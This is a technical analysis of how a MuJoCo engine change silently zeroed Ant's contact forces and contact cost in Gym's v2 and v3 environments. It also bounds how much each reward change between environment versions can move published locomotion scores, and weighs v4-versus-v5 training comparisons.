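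### A version pin in place of a repair

The Gym maintainers decided to go back to the older engine. In the thread pratikac had started, one of them saw "no compelling reason to upgrade" and asked for objections. Another user listed several, but the maintainer went ahead, arguing that the environments "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway".

The decision took effect in gym 0.15.4, on 8 November 2019. The changelog entry reads "Removed mujoco >= 2.0 support due to lack of tests". It does not mention contact forces or rewards, so it gave researchers no reason to suspect that recent Ant scores included no contact cost. In *fix build*, a later discussion about Gym's automated tests, a maintainer recalled that MuJoCo 2.0 had broken several things and that the team had decided fixing them all was not worth the investment.

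The removal was a version pin, a line in the package's requirements that sets which release of another package the installer fetches. Anyone who installed Gym together with its MuJoCo requirements now got the old bindings. But users could still install newer bindings separately and load Ant-v2 with them, and the environment ran without an error or warning.

For Ant-v3 and earlier, the Farama Foundation still advises using a mujoco-py release below 2.0 to report results with contact forces. OpenAI's *Releases* page for mujoco-py shows that the package's version numbers begin with the MuJoCo version it supports, so "below 2.0" in practice means MuJoCo 1.5 for v2 and v3.

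The same note allows newer releases for experiments that do not use contact forces. This exemption is misleading because Ant-v2 always subtracts the contact cost from the reward, and Ant-v3 does so unless the user sets its weight to zero. A researcher who ignores the 84 contact-force values will therefore still get different rewards from the two engines.

### Ten million random steps

More than two years after the pin, JamesKCS (2022) tested the environment much more thoroughly in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*. The test ran on gym 0.17.1 with MuJoCo 2.1.0, even though that gym release dates from March 2020, after the pin.

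The first test ran ten million steps with random actions, and all 84 contact-force entries stayed at zero. JamesKCS posted the program used for the later tests. It takes a random action at every step, resets the robot when an episode ends, and records the minimum and maximum of each of the 111 observation entries. If both are zero, the entry was zero throughout the run.

| Environment | Engine | Bindings | Random steps | The 84 contact entries |
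|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-v2 | MuJoCo 2.1.0 | mujoco-py | 10 million | all zero throughout |
| Ant-v2 | MuJoCo 2.1.1 | dm_control | 100,000 | all zero throughout |
| Ant-v3 | MuJoCo 2.1.1 | dm_control | 10,000 | similar result |
| Ant-v2 | MuJoCo 1.5 | mujoco-py | 1 million | 54 entries reach the clipping limit |

The two middle rows come from a modified copy of Gym that the user ikostrikov had asked JamesKCS to try. It replaced mujoco-py with dm_control, a DeepMind package that also lets Python programs call MuJoCo. The forces stayed at zero, as expected from the engine's change list, because changing the bindings could not fix the problem unless something also called the missing function.

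The 27 entries for position and velocity behaved normally on both engines. The torso's height ranged from 0.24 to 1.19 metres in the 100,000 steps on MuJoCo 2.1.1 and from 0.23 to 1.23 metres in the million steps on MuJoCo 1.5. The second range is slightly wider because the run was longer. The robot was evidently hitting the ground on the newer engine too.

The output from MuJoCo 1.5 shows what working contact forces look like. Nine bodies registered contact: the torso and the two outer links of each leg. For each of them, the first five numbers reached both −1 and 1, the limits at which Ant clips the forces. The sixth reached 1 but never fell below 0. That is how a vertical force from the ground should behave, since the ground can push a robot up but cannot pull it down. (It also suggests that the array holds the torques first and the forces second, the reverse of the order in the Farama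 Foundation's documentation.)

The other 30 entries stayed at zero even on MuJoCo 1.5. Six belong to the fixed background, and 24 to the four links where the legs join the torso, which presumably never touched the ground. Some zeros in Ant's observation are therefore normal, so repeating the test requires checking that all 84 entries are zero over a run long enough to include many contacts. Ten million steps, or 10,000 full-length episodes, are far more than enough.

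ikostrikov then reproduced the split. Gym's development version gave zeros, while the released package, which required MuJoCo 1.5, gave correct forces.

Together with the change list, these tests leave no real doubt that the contact cost in Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 is exactly zero on MuJoCo 2.0 and later, whatever the robot does. They do not show how large the cost would have been if the contact forces had been reported correctly. The program recorded only each entry's highest and lowest values, so an entry that reached 1 once in a million steps looks the same as one that reached it at every footfall. The tests also used random actions and trained no agent, so they cannot show whether removing the cost changes how a trained agent moves or which algorithm performs best.

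### Attempts at a repair

Either the maintainers of mujoco-py or the maintainers of the environments could have restored the forces for everyone. Individual users could also restore them for themselves, because mujoco-py had given direct access to the engine's functions since version 1.50.

*Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext*, pull request 659 to mujoco-py, proposed having the bindings compute the `cfrc_ext` array automatically. Its author wanted to stop Gym from "producing incorrect results" with MuJoCo 2 and noted that many people were using the two together. It replaced pull request 594, an earlier attempt by the same author that had come from another user's copy of the code.

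A fix in the bindings would have reached v2 and v3 at once without any edit to the environments, but it would have been another silent change. Ant-v2 on MuJoCo 2.1 would have had no contact cost before the mujoco-py update and a working one after it. Even if a paper named both the environment and the engine, readers could not have determined from that which reward it used.

The fix does not seem to have reached an official release. In *Support for Mujoco 2.1.0*, a request for mujoco-py to support the newly free engine, one user asked for the contact forces to be fixed at the same time. OpenAI's notes for the release that followed, 2.1.12.14, mention support for MuJoCo 2.1 but not the contact forces. The Farama Foundation still warns about v3 and earlier.

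The fix that reached users was in the v4 environment code, which calls mj_rnePostConstraint directly after the engine finishes its simulation steps. As a result, cfrc_ext holds real forces whether or not the robot has sensors, and Gym's documentation therefore exempts Ant-v4 from the warning. The maintainers closed JamesKCS's report with another pull request, #2595.

The maintainers left v2 and v3 unchanged, which rodrigodelazcano confirmed in a thread that Lightrun copied. The contact cost in those versions therefore still depends on the engine. In v4, fixing the contact-force array had little effect on most scores because the default reward did not include the contact cost.

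EnvPool users can match observations from before v5 on a current engine by switching off the post_constraint setting, which, judging by its name, controls the same function. That description covers more versions than the fault affects, since v4 already calls the function.

### Why the fault lasted

More than three years passed between MuJoCo 2.0 and the release of v4. For most of that time, the fault was described publicly on GitHub, but researchers had to search for that information.

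Training did not reveal that the contact forces were zero, because the environment still gave the forward and healthy rewards and still penalized large actions. An agent could learn to run, and its return would rise as usual. To notice the zeros, a researcher would have had to compare two engines or inspect the force values directly. rodrigodelazcano cited successful learning without contact forces as a reason to make them optional in v4.

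The messages users did receive were of little help. When JamesKCS loaded Ant-v2, Gym warned that the environment was out of date and recommended Ant-v3, but JamesKCS tried that and got zeros again. Gymnasium's *v0.24.0 Release Notes*, which announced v4, included a remark about Ant's contact parameter but did not name the engine or releases it applied to.

Going back to MuJoCo 1.5 was also unattractive. It was a commercial product that needed an activation key, and JamesKCS believed that it still required a paid licence and worked poorly on computing clusters. A maintainer also said in *fix build* that it had never worked well with Python 3.8 and 3.9.

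The newer engine, by contrast, became free. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2022) records that version 2.1.0, of 18 October 2021, removed the licence manager. By early 2022 there was also a free licence for the old versions, but JamesKCS learned of it only from ikostrikov's reply. JamesKCS had followed installation instructions that called for mujoco-py 2.1 and MuJoCo 2.1.0, and Ant-v2 has no contact cost with that combination.

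## How much each change can alter a return

The GitHub tests showed that the contact cost was missing, but not how many points it was worth. The return is a sum of reward terms, so if a robot makes the same movements under both reward formulas, removing a term changes the return by exactly that term's total over the episode. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves the same for expected returns. If a reward is a weighted sum of terms, a fixed policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its expected returns from the individual terms.

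Whether a given number of points matters depends on the usual size of the scores. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares its neural network design, SimbaV2, with older methods such as TD3, a widely used algorithm from 2018. The paper lists all the scores below under v4 of the environments. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals from five training runs.

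| Robot | Random actions | TD3 | SimbaV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −70 | 3942 | 7429 [7209, 7649] |
| Hopper | 19 | 3226 | 4053 [3928, 4178] |
| Humanoid | 120 | 5165 | 10,545 [10,195, 10,896] |
| Walker2d | 3 | 3946 | 6938 [6691, 7185] |

### Ant: at most 39 points per episode

Clipping puts a hard limit on Ant's contact cost.

- After clipping, every entry of cfrc_ext lies between −1 and 1, so its square is at most 1.
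- The array has 84 entries. Six belong to the fixed background and are always zero, which leaves 78.
- The largest possible cost per step is 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039.
- Over a full episode of 1000 steps, that comes to 39.

An Ant could lose 39 points only if all 13 of its body parts had large forces and torques in every direction at every step. In a million random steps that JamesKCS ran on MuJoCo 1.5, only nine parts registered contact, and a robot that runs well should touch the ground mostly with its feet.

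| Parts in contact throughout | Entries | Largest cost per step | Over 1000 steps | Share of TD3 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 78 | 0.039 | 39 | 1.0% |
| The nine in JamesKCS's test | 54 | 0.027 | 27 | 0.7% |
| Four feet | 24 | 0.012 | 12 | 0.3% |
| Two feet | 12 | 0.006 | 6 | 0.2% |

Even the largest possible contact cost, 39 points, would be hard to see in published results. SimbaV2's confidence interval for Ant extends 220 points to either side of the mean, more than five times as much. Lee and colleagues also report normalised scores, on which random actions score 0 and TD3 scores 1. For Ant, those scores correspond to returns of −70 and 3942, so one unit is 4012 points and the largest contact cost would lower SimbaV2's score from 1.87 to 1.86.

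The contact cost can change the gap between two agents by at most 39 points, because each agent loses between 0 and 39. If one trained Ant beats another by 100 points without the contact cost, it still wins by at least 61 when the cost is included.

The contact cost can be a larger share of the return for an untrained Ant. Random actions incur a control cost of about 1.33 per step and the healthy reward adds 1, for a net loss of 0.33. If forward movement averages zero, a return of −70 corresponds to an episode of roughly 210 steps. The contact cost over such an episode could reach 210 × 0.027 = 5.7, or 8 per cent of the return's magnitude. The early part of a learning curve may therefore shift visibly in relative terms, while the end hardly moves.

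### Why an ordinary footfall reaches the clipping limit

The Ant is very light. According to the Farama Foundation, it weighs 910.88 grams, of which the torso accounts for 327.25 grams and each leg for 145.91. Its weight as a force is

0.911 kg × 9.81 m/s² = 8.94 N

When the robot stands on four feet, each foot carries about 8.94 / 4 = 2.2 newtons. The clipping limit for a force is 1 newton, which a foot reaches when it carries just a ninth of the robot's weight. At or above that limit, the upward force on the foot adds the full 0.0005 to the cost.

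The other five entries for that foot may also reach the limit. Horizontal forces depend on how hard the foot pushes forwards or sideways, and torques depend on its distance from the robot's centre of mass. A force of 2.2 newtons produces a torque of 1 newton-metre at about 0.45 metres, a short distance for a robot 75 centimetres tall with outstretched legs. Each foot on the ground therefore reduces the reward by between 0.0005 and 0.003 per step. A gait with two feet down on average reduces an episode's return by between 1 and 6 points.

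Ant's contact cost is intended to discourage violent impacts, but clipping leaves it almost unable to do so, because the clipped cost depends mostly on how many body parts touch something and barely on how hard they hit it. A single force of 50 newtons adds 0.0005 to the cost, whereas without clipping it would add 0.0005 × 2500 = 1.25, more than the healthy reward.

The contact cost also gives the agent little reason to change its gait in other ways. Keeping one foot off the ground for a whole 1,000-step episode saves at most 3 points, or 0.003 per step. The agent would gain as much by running 0.003 m/s faster. A torque of about 0.08 on a single joint has a control cost of the same size, since 0.5 × 0.077² ≈ 0.003.

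### Humanoid: no useful upper limit

Humanoid's forces are not clipped before they enter the formula, so their squares can be very large, although the weight is a thousand times smaller than Ant's. The table shows the penalty when one force component has the given size and all others are zero.

| Force component | Cost per step | Share of healthy reward | Over 1000 such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 0.005 | 0.1% | 5 |
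| 300 N | 0.045 | 0.9% | 45 |
| 1000 N | 0.5 | 10% | 500 |
| 2000 N | 2 | 40% | 2000 |
| 3162 N | 5 | 100% | 5000 |
| 4472 N or more | 10 | 200% | 10,000 |

The last row shows the ceiling on the penalty. A robot that hit it on every step would lose 10,000 points, nearly all of SimbaV2's return. This is useless as a bound on the score, because no robot that keeps running could collide so violently for 1000 steps in a row. All of these figures assume that the environment applies the weight before the ceiling. The formula printed by the Farama Foundation has the reverse order, which would make the largest possible penalty two million times smaller.

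The documentation gives no measured contact costs for a trained Humanoid, but they can be roughly estimated from the robot's weight. Over a steady gait, the average upward force from the ground must equal that weight. If the robot has a mass of 40 kilograms, the force averages 392 newtons, and the cost depends on how the gait distributes it.

- **Standing on both feet.** Each foot carries 196 N. The cost per step is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 2 × 196² = 0.038, or 38 points over 1000 steps.
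- **One foot always on the ground.** It carries 392 N. The cost is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 392² = 0.077 per step, or 77 points.
- **One foot on the ground half of the time.** While it is down it must carry 785 N, to make up for the time in the air. The cost is 0.308 on those steps and 0.154 on average, or 154 points.
- **One foot on the ground a quarter of the time.** It carries 1570 N while down. The average cost is 0.308 per step, or 308 points.

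With one foot down at a time, the total penalty is 77 points divided by the fraction of time that the foot spends on the ground. Shorter, harder footfalls increase the penalty because the formula squares the force. These figures are low for each gait because they assume a constant upward force during contact, which excludes brief spikes at landing, and leave out horizontal forces and torques. Doubling the robot's assumed mass would quadruple the penalty.

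A running Humanoid would therefore plausibly lose between several tens and a few hundred points per episode. A loss of 154 points would be 3 per cent of TD3's return and 1.5 per cent of SimbaV2's. That is a larger share than Ant could ever lose, and it approaches the 350-point half-width of SimbaV2's confidence interval. Two Humanoid agents could also differ in contact cost by a hundred points or more if one lands softly and the other lands hard, so the Ant argument about gaps between agents does not apply to Humanoid.

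Unlike Ant's penalty, this one encourages gentle landings. A 1000-newton impact subtracts 0.5 from the reward, as much as the robot gains by moving at 0.4 m/s for one step (1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5). An agent could therefore get a higher return by moving slightly slower if that softened its footfalls.

Humanoid-v5 returns each reward term separately at every step, so anyone with a trained agent could check the estimate by adding up the contact costs over a few episodes.

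### The healthy reward on the step of a fall

Before v5, a robot received one extra healthy reward when it fell. Removing it lowers the average return by that reward times the share of episodes that end in a fall. The figures in the next table apply when every episode ends in a fall.

| Robot | Unearned reward | Share of random return | Share of TD3 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 5.3% | 0.03% |
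| Walker2d | 1 | 36% | 0.03% |
| Ant | 1 | 1.4% of the 70-point loss | 0.03% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 4.2% | 0.10% |

The difference for Walker2d is one point, which amounts to 36 per cent because its random return is close to zero.

The percentages for Hopper and Humanoid reflect how short untrained episodes are. A Humanoid whose 17 actions are drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 has an average control cost of 0.1 × 17 × 0.16 / 3 = 0.09 per step, compared with a healthy reward of 5. Ignoring forward movement, a return of 120 means it falls after about 25 steps, so about one in 25 of its healthy rewards is unearned.

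The correction also changes the incentive to stay upright, but only slightly. Most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying one that is k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is often 0.99. A simple example, counting only healthy rewards, is a Hopper that can either fall now or survive one more step and then fall.

- Before v5, falling now earned 1 and falling one step later earned 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Surviving the extra step was worth 0.99.
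- In v5, falling now earns 0 and falling one step later earns 1. Surviving the extra step is worth 1.

The advantage of staying up therefore grows by 1 per cent. This should matter little to an ideal learner. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports faster learning, which would therefore have to come from the way a particular algorithm estimates future rewards from limited experience. For example, a neural network may more easily learn that a fall is bad when the reward for it no longer includes the usual bonus.

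### Settings that can outweigh both corrections

Two other changes from the version history can move a score further than Ant's contact cost or the last healthy reward.

Raising the step limit can also increase a return. An Ant with TD3's return earns about 3.9 points per step if it stays up for all 1000 steps. Every 100 steps that v1 added to the limit would have added about 390 points to its return, ten times the largest possible contact cost.

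The other is the control weight, which in the old Hopper example is 100 times the default. With that value, a Hopper at full torque would lose 300 points over 1000 steps instead of 3. If actions were spread uniformly over the allowed range, the average squared action would be one third, and the loss would be 100 points instead of 1. The difference of 99 to 297 points is between 3 and 9 per cent of TD3's Hopper return.

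### Scoring effects and learning effects

The bounds above cover only the scoring effect, which is the change in the return when behaviour stays the same. Researchers normally train a new agent in each version, so there may also be a learning effect, where the agent learns to behave differently under a different reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes the same limit of its own method. Its predictions for each reward term describe one learned policy, so researchers cannot reweight them to predict what will happen once the agent has optimised its policy for the new weights.

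For Ant, the scoring bound does still limit what a perfect learner could lose. Write A for the return without the contact cost and B for the return with it. For every policy, B is no larger than A and no more than 39 below it. Then:

1. The policy that is best under B scores at least as much under A as under B, because A leaves out a penalty.
2. Under B, it scores at least as much as the policy that is best under A, because it is the best one there.
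3. Under B, the policy that is best under A scores at most 39 less than it does under A.

An agent that perfectly maximised the return with the contact cost would therefore come within 39 points of the best possible return, measured without that cost, so the penalty cannot make a much worse gait optimal. If Ants trained with the contact cost end up several hundred points behind, the change in reward incentives does not explain the gap. The likely causes are an imperfect learning process, different observations or chance.

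Real algorithms are imperfect, though, and small terms can affect training. Lee and colleagues scale their rewards but do not subtract the average, because adding or subtracting a constant at every step can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. Suppose one Ant policy earns 4.00 per step and falls after 900 steps, for a return of 3600, while another earns 3.59 per step for 1000 steps, for a return of 3590. Adding 0.2 to every step raises the returns to 3780 and 3790, so the second policy now has the higher return. The contact cost has a similar effect if it is about the same at every step, but it is no more than 0.039 per step, so it would change the original 10-point gap by less than 4 points.

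Reward weights can affect what a robot learns as well as how it is scored. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an experiment with Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a Gym task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain. Untrained robots fall far more often than they make progress, so the penalty for failure dominated their early decisions and many learned to stand still. The researchers then set the penalty's weight to 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over the first 200,000 training updates, with ten trials per group, robots with the changing weight made significantly more forward progress than robots with a constant weight of 1.

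Both groups finished with the same reward formula, so their final returns were directly comparable, but one group learned faster. The experiment supports the general idea that rewards around a fall can slow early learning. It is weak evidence about v5 because it changed the penalty by a factor of 100, whereas v5 removes a single healthy reward at the end of an episode.

The same paper also explains why a term's share of the return is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. It measures a term's influence as how much the agent's preferred change of action would differ if its value estimate left that term out. A term that adds the same amount whatever the agent does has no influence by this measure, however large it is. For an Ant that never falls, the healthy reward adds 1000 points per episode but gives it no reason to prefer one gait over another. Influence also changes during training.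 In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the crash penalty's influence was strong at first and weaker later.

Changes to the observation do not affect scoring, because the reward formula does not depend on what the agent can see. They can affect learning, and arithmetic cannot put a limit on that effect. Ant-v5 gives the agent 78 contact inputs that Ant-v4 leaves out by default, and these could help it time its steps or only add to the numbers the network has to process. In v2 and v3, MuJoCo 2.0 affected both scoring and learning, because it set the contact inputs to zero along with the contact cost. The comparison of rewards by anyboby in *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2* tested only the effect on scoring.

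## Training experiments that compare versions

The contact cost and the observations both changed between Ant-v4 and Ant-v5. The contact cost has a known maximum, but nobody can calculate how well an agent will learn when its observations change too, so estimating the total effect requires training agents on each version. Few such comparisons exist, and the first led to a dispute.

### The experiment behind Ant-v4's default

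Ant-v4 leaves the contact forces off because the Gym maintainers had found "significantly worse performance" with them on. Their experiment is in pull request 2762, but neither Gym's release notes nor the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gym gives the algorithm, the number of training steps, the number of seeds (independent runs with different random numbers), or the size of the performance difference.

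After Kallinteris objected that the two groups of agents had trained on different reward functions, rodrigodelazcano withdrew the original explanation that observing the forces had harmed performance. In the thread that Lightrun copied, he promised to run the suggested experiments that weekend to make sure. A second maintainer wanted the results added to the pull request.

Kallinteris was right about the design, but rodrigodelazcano conceded more than he needed to. Ant's contact cost can lower a return by at most 39 points, about 1 per cent of a good score. That difference would not look significant on a plot where repeated runs differ by hundreds of points. If the gap was much larger than 39 points, most of it came from agents learning to behave differently, and the extra observations could still have caused that. The experiment neither proved nor disproved the original explanation.

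The Farama Foundation's current Ant page no longer warns that contact forces can make training worse.

### The tests behind v5

In its v5 announcement, the Farama Foundation claims that training is 5 to 7 per cent faster without the always-zero observations and that learning is faster with the corrected healthy reward. It gives no returns, seeds or step counts for either claim, and it does not say whether restoring the contact cost improves or worsens performance.

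"Faster training" in the first claim probably means less computing time. A neural network multiplies each input by a set of weights, so an input that is always zero contributes nothing to the output, and training never adjusts its weights. Removing that input saves some arithmetic and loses no information. The removal could still affect learning slightly, because many networks scale their random starting weights by the number of inputs. Papers usually compare agents after a fixed number of steps, so reducing computing time would not change their scores.

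The second claim is about learning itself, so it could affect published scores. The best available check comes from a paper with a different purpose.

### Two algorithms on v4 and v5

*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm called AA-PDA and compares it with PPO. Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data that the current policy collects. The main results use v4 of the MuJoCo environments, and an appendix repeats the comparison on v5.

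The researchers trained agents with ten seeds for each algorithm and environment. Training lasted one million steps, with an additional three-million-step run for Humanoid. The score is the mean return over the last five evaluations of each run, with ten test episodes per evaluation. The ranges in the v4 and v5 columns below extend two standard errors either side of the mean, roughly a 95 per cent confidence interval. The ranges for the differences combine the v4 and v5 standard errors as if the runs were independent.

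| Robot | Algorithm | v4 | v5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | AA-PDA | 3568.2 ± 285.6 | 2625.1 ± 232.8 | −943 ± 368 |
| Ant | PPO | 2589.5 ± 244.0 | 1115.4 ± 155.5 | −1474 ± 289 |
| Hopper | AA-PDA | 2944.3 ± 454.7 | 2693.9 ± 534.3 | −250 ± 702 |
| Hopper | PPO | 2329.7 ± 354.3 | 2397.8 ± 116.6 | +68 ± 373 |
| Walker2d | AA-PDA | 4367.1 ± 547.5 | 3642.3 ± 844.2 | −725 ± 1006 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3277.0 ± 457.6 | 3796.7 ± 543.7 | +520 ± 711 |
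| Humanoid, 3M steps | AA-PDA | 5020.0 ± 277.9 | 5180.1 ± 214.9 | +160 ± 351 |
| Humanoid, 3M steps | PPO | 933.3 ± 191.4 | 941.5 ± 182.6 | +8 ± 265 |
| HalfCheetah | AA-PDA | 5174.6 ± 456.2 | 5174.6 ± 456.2 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 4067.5 ± 346.1 | 4067.5 ± 346.1 | 0 |
| Swimmer | AA-PDA | 111.3 ± 19.5 | 111.3 ± 19.5 | 0 |
| Swimmer | PPO | 54.2 ± 9.3 | 54.2 ± 9.3 | 0 |

Ant is the only robot whose score clearly changed. AA-PDA lost 26 per cent of its return and PPO lost 57 per cent.

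HalfCheetah and Swimmer have identical scores in the v4 and v5 tables, down to the last digit. They are the two robots whose rewards and observations did not change in v5, so the same seeds on the same computer could reproduce each run exactly. The researchers may instead have copied the v4 results. If they did rerun the agents, the match means that nothing else in the set-up changed between the two tables.

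The other robots' scores would differ somewhat even if v5 were no harder or easier than v4. A change in a single reward or observation slightly alters the network's weights, so the agent takes different actions and the two runs diverge. After that, using the same seed for both versions controls for chance no better than using different seeds.

### Why Ant fell so far

The scoring changes are far too small to explain Ant's drop of 943 points for AA-PDA and 1474 for PPO. The contact cost can remove at most 39 points and the healthy-reward correction at most 1. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since both drops are several times their standard errors. The agents trained on v5 must therefore have behaved differently.

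PPO's mean score on Ant-v5 was 1115, close to the roughly 1000 points an Ant earns by standing still for a whole episode. Gao and colleagues attribute AA-PDA's early scores on Ant-v4 to the healthy reward it collected through stable behaviour. The PPO agents on v5 may have stopped improving at a similar stage, though agents that run for a while and then fall could also average 1115.

The other robots help to narrow down the cause, because v5 changed a different combination of things for each.

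| Robot | Contact forces observed | Contact cost in reward | Healthy reward corrected | Clear change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | added | added | yes | large drop |
| Humanoid | in both versions | added | yes | none |
| HumanoidStandup | in both versions | in both versions | no | none |
| Hopper | never | never | yes | none |
| Walker2d | never | never | yes | none |
| HalfCheetah, Swimmer | never | never | no | none |

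The Hopper comparison nearly isolates the effect of the healthy-reward correction, and neither algorithm's final score changed clearly. The correction could still speed up learning, as the Farama Foundation claims, because an agent can learn faster early on and reach the same final score. But these results suggest that the correction is an unlikely cause of Ant's drop. Walker2d received the same correction along with better grip on the right foot. One algorithm's score rose and the other's fell, both by amounts that chance could explain.

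The **Humanoid** comparison nearly isolates the effect of the contact cost, because Humanoid-v4 included contact forces in its observations but had no cost for them. After three million steps, AA-PDA scored 160 points higher on v5, with a range from 191 lower to 511 higher. The restored cost could easily have lowered the score by several tens of points without being detectable in that range, but a loss as large as Ant's would have been detectable.

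The other Humanoid results are less informative about how a contact cost affects running, because the agents had barely learned to stand. PPO scored about 940 after three million training steps. The robot earns 5 points per step for staying upright, so it typically fell within about 190 steps. After one million training steps, neither algorithm did better than that on either version.

**HumanoidStandup** kept both the contact forces and their cost, and lost only the observations that were always zero. AA-PDA scored 161,184.5 on v4 and 161,199.0 on v5, which is consistent with the zeros having no effect on learning.

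Ant is therefore the only robot that gained informative observations and the only one whose score collapsed, so the observations are the most likely explanation. The cost is a weak alternative explanation, even if Ant reacts to it differently from Humanoid, because it is at most 0.039 per step, which Ant could offset by running 0.039 m/s faster.

Extra observations could plausibly make learning harder. In the random-action test by JamesKCS, 54 of Ant's contact entries varied, and all 54 reached the clipping limit. An ordinary footfall is enough to reach it, so during running these inputs probably jump between zero and the limits as the feet land and lift. Gao and colleagues used small networks with 64 units per layer, so going from 27 inputs to 105 raises the number of weights between the inputs and the first layer from 1728 to 6720. The agent must learn to use many abruptly changing inputs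 from the same million steps of experience.

The best published evidence on contact observations alone suggests the opposite. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports an experiment in PyBullet, a different physics simulator, where the robots normally observe which of their parts are touching the ground. Removing this information lowered Ant's final reward but did not affect Hopper, Walker2D or HalfCheetah. The paper suggests that Ant depends more on this information because it has six points of contact, while HalfCheetah has four, Walker2D has two and Hopper has one.

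Both results can be right. PyBullet gives a yes or no for each contact point, while Gymnasium gives six numbers for each of 13 body parts. *Learning to Locomote* cautions that other ways of representing contact, such as forces, could produce different outcomes. But the PyBullet result rules out any general claim that contact information makes Ant harder to learn.

Adding contact forces to the observations cannot lower the best possible return, because a policy can ignore them. The drop in Ant's return must therefore come from how these algorithms learn within a limited number of steps, and it might shrink with longer training or a different algorithm.

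### What the Ant result implies for v2 and v3

Gao and colleagues' comparison of Ant-v4 and Ant-v5 nearly repeats the disputed experiment in pull request 2762. Ant-v5 has the same informative observations and contact cost as Ant-v4 with use_contact_forces switched on, but it leaves out six observations that were always zero and corrects the healthy reward on the step of a fall. The results therefore give good reason to believe the maintainers' report of worse performance. However, the comparison has the flaw that Kallinteris identified, because the observations and the cost still changed together.

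The comparison is also relevant to the silent change in Ant-v2 and Ant-v3, where upgrading MuJoCo from 1.5 to 2.0 or later was similar to going from Ant-v5 back to Ant-v4. With MuJoCo 1.5, the observation and reward both included real contact forces, as they do in Ant-v5. With 2.0 or later, the forces were zero in both, so the agent got the same information and reward as in Ant-v4 with its default settings.

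If old algorithms reacted as AA-PDA and PPO did, the upgrade could have *raised* an Ant score by several hundred points or more, far above the 39 that the missing cost could add directly. This estimate is indirect, since the engines also differ in other ways and Gao and colleagues did not train on v2 or v3. Still, it is a reason to apply the 39-point limit only to re-scoring the same behaviour, since the scores of two separately trained Ants can differ by much more.

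### Whether the ranking of algorithms survives

Researchers often care less about the scores themselves than about which algorithm scores higher. On v4, AA-PDA scored higher than PPO on all six robots. On v5, it did so on all but Walker2d, where its lead of 1090 points became a deficit of 154. That deficit could easily be due to chance, so the v5 results alone don't show which algorithm is better on Walker2d.

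The ranking on Ant stayed the same, but the margin grew. PPO reached 73 per cent of AA-PDA's return on v4 and 42 per cent on v5, so a paper could report AA-PDA as 38 per cent better than PPO using v4, or 135 per cent better using v5.

AA-PDA may also have done better on v4 because it was tuned there. Gao and colleagues chose its two main settings on Hopper-v4 and Walker2d-v4 and kept them fixed. From v4 to v5, AA-PDA's mean fell on both robots while PPO's rose. This is consistent with the settings suiting v4 particularly well, although none of these four differences is clear on its own.

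*Can we hop in general?* (2024) found that results depended much more on the variant when it compared versions of Hopper from different benchmark suites. The choice of suite could drastically change how algorithms compared, and the variants did not seem representative of each other. These variants differ from one another far more than Hopper-v4 differs from Hopper-v5, so the result is not evidence that v5 changes rankings.

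*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), which predates v4, mentions a comparison in which a baseline algorithm performed similarly across older Gym versions on most environments, but not all. This resembles the v4 and v5 results, where one robot accounts for nearly all of the clear change.

### A general warning without a matched comparison

SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark* advises users to expect scores 10 to 30 per cent lower on v5 than on v4. SLM Lab is a reinforcement learning library, and its developers tested three algorithms on v5 between January and March 2026, with four seeds each.

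The rule is not based on a matched test. The page's only results labeled "v4" come from Roboschool, an abandoned set of similar robot tasks. The Roboschool environments have v1 in their names, so the "v4" label apparently refers to a release of SLM Lab.

The 20 per cent rule also doesn't fit the results from Gao and colleagues. HalfCheetah and Swimmer did not change, AA-PDA's mean on Humanoid rose by 3 per cent after three million steps, and PPO's mean on Ant fell by 57 per cent. Correcting old scores by a flat 20 per cent would therefore introduce errors for most robots. SLM Lab also attributes the difference partly to new termination conditions, but the v5 changelog for Ant lists none.

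The v5 scores themselves are more useful because they show that Ant-v5 is learnable. PPO reached 2138 with ten million steps, SAC reached 4943 with two million, and CrossQ reached 4517 with three million. SAC and CrossQ are off-policy algorithms, which reuse old data. PPO's score is almost twice what Gao and colleagues obtained after one million steps, which is consistent with v5 slowing PPO's learning without lowering the score it can eventually reach. But SLM Lab also used larger networks and settings tuned separately for Ant, and either could explain the higher score.

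### A design that would separate the causes

To find out why Ant's score fell, researchers need to vary the observations and the contact cost separately. Ant-v5 allows this through its arguments `include_cfrc_ext_in_observation` and `contact_cost_weight`.

Testing two values for each of the two arguments gives four groups of agents. All four groups can use Ant-v5, so the healthy-reward correction and the engine stay constant. The last two columns show the scores PPO would get if one of the two changes alone had caused the entire drop that Gao and colleagues found.

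| Forces observed | Contact cost | Equivalent default | If the observations caused the drop | If the cost caused the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | Ant-v4 | 2590 | 2590 |
| yes | no | none | 1115 | 2590 |
| no | yes | none | 2590 | 1115 |
| yes | yes | Ant-v5 | 1115 | 1115 |

The first and last rows are the same under both explanations. A comparison of the v4 and v5 defaults includes only those two settings, and the disputed experiment had essentially the same two. The middle rows are needed to distinguish between the explanations. If both stayed near 2590, only the combination would be harmful.

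The researchers would also have to score all four groups by one formula. The simplest choice is to leave the contact cost out:

score = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost

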